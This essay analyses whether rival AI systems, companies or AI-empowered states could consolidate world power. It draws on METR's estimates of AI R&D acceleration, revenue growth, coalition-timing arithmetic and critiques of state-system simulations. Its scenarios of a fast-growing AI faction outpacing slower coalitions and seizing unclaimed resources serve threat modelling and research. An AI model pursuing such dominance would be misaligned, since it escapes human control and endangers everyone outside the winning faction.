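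Countries that trade freely grow together as one large economy, so trade changes which country or bloc counts as the leader. A country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow a united bloc with three-quarters. Forethought therefore concludes that, to outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, accept some short-term losses and prevent others from copying its technology. The United States now has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a gain like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise its share to about 70 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also draws on the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew much faster than the rest of the world.

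The fear of being excluded next, which protects essential states in game theory, could also keep a bloc from outgrowing everyone else. In Forethought's example, 51 of 100 equal people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a split.

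According to the essay, it is plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere, a company with $1 trillion would need to double its capital every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion. If each doubling took a year, as Forethought earlier estimated for the period just after AI can do nearly all work, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

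A lead could also be temporary. If software progress slows before the leader has built enough factories and power stations, other countries can obtain equally good AI and catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by seizing unclaimed resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

#### How uneven progress is now

The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only about 1.4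 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the main conclusion.

Google's experience seemed different. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating parts of the work. In late November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that Google attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The difference between the two developers may therefore be shrinking.

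If two developers start level and one progresses twice as fast, its lead grows each year by a year of the slower developer's progress. Public test scores do not show such a gap. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Released models may not show the full difference, however. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate also draws on models that Anthropic used only internally.

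Full automation of research would make a runaway lead more plausible, but Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that recent models were still far from it in one demanding test. They asked the models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

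Revenue is growing more unevenly than test scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the faster one would have 74 per cent of their combined revenue after one year and 89 per cent after two. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up this pace. Revenue matters here mainly because it pays for computers, which are harder to copy than software.

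### Speed

Speed alone does not change how many actors survive. In the first section's formula, the number of actors settles at σL/ω, where break-up and absorption balance. If AI systems both break up and absorb one another 100 times as often as states do, the two changes cancel out. A world that would have settled at ten actors still does, but 100 times as fast. A fall from 50 actors to about 25 takes five weeks instead of ten years.

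Speeding up a contest can change its outcome if something important to it stays slow. Governments may need months to approve a treaty and years to build power stations, so a contest that ends in five weeks would leave them no time to intervene.

The danger is much greater when only one actor grows quickly. Suppose five factions start out equally strong, and one doubles its strength every three months while the other four don't grow.

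| Months | Fast faction | Other four together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 |

The fast faction is as strong as the other four combined after six months and four times as strong after twelve. A coalition of those four that takes a year to form therefore comes too late, although it would have been four times as strong as the fast faction on the first day. If the odds of winning were proportional to strength, the coalition would have a 20 per cent chance. If they depended on the cube of strength, its chance would be below 2 per cent.

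More members would give the coalition little extra time. Against nine rivals that do not grow, the fast faction needs about nine and a half months to match their combined size, and against 99 it needs about 20. Growth among the rivals helps the coalition more. If the four others doubled every six months, the fast faction would need a year to match them.

A three-month doubling time is plausible for some measures of AI. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every three and a half months. But a system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as strong in a conflict. If strength depends on factories and power stations that double once a year, the fast faction takes two years to match the other four combined, and a coalition of those four that forms after one year is still twice as strong. The conclusion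 therefore depends on whether software or physical capital limits an AI system's power.

The coalition's year also starts only when its members notice the threat. The redactions in METR's assessment show that even an evaluator with inside access may be unable to publish the evidence rivals would need before acting. Rivals that see a lead developing may attack early, while they are still stronger, as in Krainin and Wiseman's model of shifting power.

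Diplomacy might speed up too. AI negotiators could agree on terms in hours, though they would still need to verify one another's promises, and people might insist on approving any agreement. The defenders in Cusack and Stoll's simulation have the advantage of promising help in advance, but they act only after an attack. If a rival's power doubled every three months, a standing coalition would have to respond to its rapid growth without waiting for an attack.

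## How much the models tell us about a world of rival AI systems

Researchers have no long record of rivalry between AI systems to study. Simulations of states might fill part of that gap, but how much we can learn from them depends on what we use them for.

### Possibility, dependence and forecasting

Some simulations only do mathematics that is too hard to do by hand. Pepinsky cites a 1966 program in which Klahr estimated how often majority voting produces a cycle, where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Klahr could state the rules of voting exactly, but nobody can do that for the rules of conquest, so a simulation of states has to serve other purposes.

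A simulation can prove that an outcome is possible. Many realists expected strong defences to preserve a balance of power, yet in Cederman's 1997 model strong defences could leave a single great power. One such result refutes the claim that defences always preserve a balance, but it doesn't show how often they fail in reality.

A simulation can also help researchers discover what an outcome depends on. Cusack and Stoll varied seven settings in their EARTH model and found that more state systems stayed divided when wars caused heavier losses. This is evidence about other worlds only to the extent that they share the features of EARTH that produce the result, such as losses that grow with the size of the attacker.

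Forecasting is much harder, because it requires the right numbers as well as the right mechanism, and for AI systems we can only guess the rates of break-up and absorption. In the first section's example, the two balanced at 10 states. If we knew each rate only to within a factor of three either way, they could balance anywhere from about 1 state to 90, a range that includes both a universal empire and dozens of independent powers.

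### Pepinsky's criticism

Pepinsky compares the modeller of world politics with an engineer who simulates a wing. The engineer gives the program air particles, a winged body and the forces between them, and lift appears although nobody programmed it. We can trust the result because physicists already know how air behaves and what the program can safely leave out. But scholars of international relations do not agree on who the actors are, what kind of space they occupy or which rules they follow.

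Bremer and Mihalka, Cusack and Stoll, and Cederman all made states the only actors. Other scholars think that companies, ethnic groups, social movements or individual leaders also shape events, and many of them argue that including such actors changes the causes at work as well as adding detail. The models usually use a flat map with edges, unlike the real world, and most of their wars are between neighbours. In his 2003 article, Cederman acknowledges evidence that states fight their allies' enemies more often than their neighbours, but he still models war as a conflict between neighbours.

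Pepinsky's deeper objection is that simulated data cannot test the theory that generated them. If states in a program are written to attack whenever they are strong enough, a thousand runs full of attacks confirm only that the program works. More runs show the program's behaviour more precisely but don't make its rules any more credible.

A good match with real data is not enough to show that a model has found the real cause, because a modeller who gets an absurd result, such as a world without war, can keep adjusting the parameters until the output looks realistic. Pepinsky illustrates the problem with an alternative to Cederman's simulation of war sizes. In this alternative, each state's leader alone decides on war, and leaders become less willing to go on fighting as a war grows. With a suitable spread of preferences among leaders, the model also produces many small wars and a few huge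 ones, in the same pattern as the historical data, even though Pepinsky considers its assumptions wildly inaccurate.

### How far testing can answer it

Part of this criticism applies to any theory. A historian who explains Qin's victory also has to assume who the important actors were, and may never write those assumptions down. A modeller has to state them in the program, and other researchers can then change one and see what happens. Madge and colleagues did this with Turchin's 2013 model and found that it depended on states attacking with little regard for their targets' strength.

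Cederman defends simulations as heuristic tools that expose faulty reasoning and show under what conditions a claim holds. Pepinsky accepts that this is useful but warns against confusing an analogy with an analysis.

Researchers have tested some of the assumptions that Pepinsky questioned. Johnson and colleagues usually got a single state with either of two kinds of map edge. But Axelrod and Minta Gómez both found that results changed greatly when every actor could reach every other, which supports Pepinsky's concern about the shape of the world. The choice of map is therefore a substantive assumption in a model of rival AI systems.

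Lazer worries about changes that look even less important. Lazer watched Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial-life research, try to get 100 students at a summer school to act out the Game of Life, a program in which each cell of a grid switches on or off depending on its neighbours. Someone always made a mistake that ruined the pattern, and Langton gave up after almost an hour. If each student makes a mistake one time in a hundred, all 100 get a step right only 37 per cent of the time, and they get ten steps right in a row about once in 23,000 attempts.

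Lazer's remedy is to test each claim across a large sample of the possible combinations of a model's settings. Seven settings with ten values each give ten million combinations, but if a claim failed in 1 per cent of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time.

Such a test still covers only the settings the modeller thought to include. A claim that fails in 1 per cent of combinations is wrong about AI systems if they fall within that 1 per cent.

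Pepinsky describes a stricter standard, under which a model's mechanisms should correspond to real ones. Taber and Timpone call this process validity. Pepinsky argues that the modeller should first check that the model contains the relevant parts. One way is to add something the theory treats as irrelevant, such as domestic politics, and see whether the outcome changes.

### Fitting the past and predicting the future

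Historical maps test a model better than simulated data does because they don't come from the program. But even a good fit may not identify the cause, since Turchin's and Bennett's models used different mechanisms and fitted the maps about equally well.

The wider field of cliodynamics has applied its theories more than it has tested them. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that about a third of the 127 works they reviewed applied no empirical method to primary data. The largest group, 35 works, concerned structural-demographic theory, the account of population growth and elite competition behind Bennett's 2016 model. Sixteen of these applied the theory to a case, while only two tried to test it. Most of the applications reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a poor one.

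One of the two tests began with Turchin's 2010 forecast that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev later checked independent data and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in every country they examined. This is stronger evidence than a fit to events the modeller already knew about. However, Turchin helped to judge his own forecast, and a single success could be luck or have another cause.

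Researchers can also make a model more credible by using it to rule out an explanation. Kondor and Turchin tested whether soil exhaustion could explain the population booms and busts of early farming societies, and concluded that it could not. A simulation of state systems would be more informative if its creators similarly named a result that would lead them to reject the mechanism it proposes.

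### The test of other state systems

Comparing many state systems is the obvious way to check whether the models have identified the right causes. Balance-of-power theorists often combine the claim that states usually balance against a threat of domination with the claim that, as a result, most systems have two or more great powers most of the time. Kaufman and colleagues separate the two claims and argue that modern Europe cannot confirm either one for the rest of the world, because scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe. Pepinsky's objection to simulated data rests on the same logic.

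*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies, ranging from the Assyrian Empire to East Asia in 1900. The researchers also used a larger database to count how many decades systems had spent in each kind of polarity. Their conclusion that much of the accepted wisdom about the balance of power fails outside Europe means a realistic model should be able to produce both lasting balances and lasting domination.

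A model should also predict which systems stay divided and which consolidate, and eight cases are a small sample for testing that. Random guessing would get at least six of the eight right 14 per cent of the time. The cases are also not fully independent, since two of the chapters deal with Rome's expansion.

An essay on four books, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), similarly concluded that the books' combined evidence rules out strong versions of the theory. A weak version might still hold if it separates Waltz's mechanism from his prediction, so that states may balance against a threat without keeping the system balanced. Simulations suit this weaker version well because the modeller programs the states' behaviour and observes the outcome separately.

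Phillips and Sharman's book *International Order in Diversity* describes an Indian Ocean system that included the Mughal Empire, a Portuguese colonial state and the Dutch and English East India Companies. According to E-International Relations' *Review*, the book's evidence seriously damages balance-of-power theory, although Phillips and Sharman do not discuss this. The case is also a reason for caution about models with only one kind of actor, since companies and governments may both be powers in a contest over AI.

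Historical research has not yet produced a theory that modellers could adopt. *Balance of Power vs. Empire in International Relations*, a University of Queensland research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, started from the premise that scholars cannot explain when and why state systems tend towards a balance of power or towards empire.

*War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* (2020) offers part of an explanation. It models a bargain between an imperial centre and a weaker state. The centre can demand tribute, which is cheap to arrange but easy to withhold, or pay for officials who collect the revenue directly. If the centre's share of the revenue is R, it can expect to receive a fraction m of it as tribute, and direct collection has a fixed cost d, then direct rule pays when

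d < (1 − m)R

With R = 50 and m = 0.8, tribute brings in 40, so direct rule is worthwhile only if it costs less than 10. Better transport and communications, which are part of what the article means by interaction capacity, lower that cost. War can enlarge empires with or without good communications, but it favours centralised rule only where communications already make direct rule attractive.

The article compares this prediction with two cases from the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Both the Oyo Empire in West Africa and Mysore in southern India faced growing military competition. Oyo, where communications were poor, did not replace tribute with direct collection, while southern India became more centralised. Two cases can show only that the theory is plausible, but Cederman and Girardin's simulation of lords and capitals also linked better transport to direct rule. Because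 these results come from a mathematical game, two historical cases and a grid simulation, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between three similar grid simulations would be.

### When five models count as one

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose we start with even odds that a world of rival AI systems would consolidate, and five models all indicate that it would. Suppose also that each result is 1.5 times as likely if the world really would consolidate as if it would not. If the models are independent, we multiply the ratios:

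1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

Odds of 7.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 88 per cent. But if all five models share the same assumptions, the last four add no evidence to the first. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, and the probability is 60 per cent.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because several of the grid models share code or an author. Cusack and Stoll extended Bremer and Mihalka's program, and Gavan Duffy then adapted theirs. Cederman created or co-created the 1997 model, Geosim, OrgForms and the model of overconfident states. In all of these, territorial states fight for land, and the winners usually use their gains to fight again. Turchin and Fernández-Villaverde worked separately and asked different questions, but their states also grow by taking neighbouring cells. If five such models count as two independent sources, the probability is 69 per cent.

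Unanimous results can be weaker evidence than a single result, because they can indicate that the models share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes every run end in consolidation, as permanent elimination did in the fair-odds illustration. Without the flaw, each model independently indicates consolidation 60 per cent of the time if consolidation is the true outcome and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. A single result in favour of consolidation then raises its probability from 50 to 53 per cent. Five unanimous results raise it only to 52 per cent, because they also raise the probability of the flaw to about 96 per cent.

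The actual models give conflicting results. In Wagner's game, essential states survive, and if that result counted against consolidation as strongly as one grid model counted for it, we would be back at even odds. EARTH and Cederman's 1997 model also differ on whether protecting weak states preserves a system. The assumptions they share evidently do not settle that question, so the differences between the two programs are a good place to look for the answer.

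Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too high for AI systems, because the assumptions the grid models share are among those most likely to fail. If each result were only 1.1 times as likely in a world that would consolidate as in one that would not, five fully independent models would raise the probability of consolidation to 62 per cent.

### What a model of AI rivals would need

A better model would let its actors copy themselves, merge and be restored from storage, and would not assume that all copies of a system act together. The recent games by Chupilkin and Payne use language models as players, but those players cannot copy themselves or merge.

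The model would also need a rule for who counts as an independent power. Most simulations count anyone who holds territory. Griffiths and McCall (2026), in *The State Made the System and the System Made the State*, argue that recognition by other states matters more where interaction capacity is high. In thinly connected systems, states have less need to be accepted by an established group of states. AI systems would be very closely connected, so an AI system's power might depend partly on whether others will trade with it and honour agreements with it.

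Modelers should use measured growth rates wherever possible and carry the uncertainty through to their results. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is about twice the old one, but it could be 1.3 or 3 times. Suppose that the old pace doubled an AI system's strength every year, and that one system grew at twice that pace while an equally strong rival stayed at the old one. After about 14 months, the faster system would be 2.2 times as strong as its rival, the ratio at which states in Cederman's 2001 model have an even chance of attacking. Reaching that ratio would take almost four years at 1.3 times the old pace and about seven months at 3 times. A coalition that needs a year to form would be in time in the first two cases but too late in the third.

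Modellers should publish results for the whole range of plausible settings instead of one typical run. For example, a chart could show the share of runs that end with a single power for each combination of the leader's growth advantage and the fraction of captured computing power it can use. If the outcome changed abruptly along some line on the chart, researchers would know which quantity they most needed to measure. Teams that start from different theories should build separate versions, since another program derived from the same earlier models would add little.

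Finally, modellers should state their predictions in advance, in terms that others can check. Poulshock, in *Clarifying the Idea of the Balance of Power*, points out that scholars still disagree about which actions count as balancing and have no clear definition of equilibrium, so a forecast that "a balance will form" is too vague to test. A testable forecast would be that the effective number of AI developers, measured by computing power, will stay above three for the next two years.

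A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, which penalises overconfidence heavily. A modeller who gives consolidation a probability of 88 per cent gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.77 if it does not. A forecast of 60 per cent gets 0.16 or 0.36 instead.

Modellers could predict events that occur often, such as yearly changes in developers' shares of computing power, or the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, such as whether copies of an AI model keep a bargain. Someone other than the modeller should score the predictions. A single forecast of the final outcome would be of little use, because that outcome can occur only once and the score would come too late to help.
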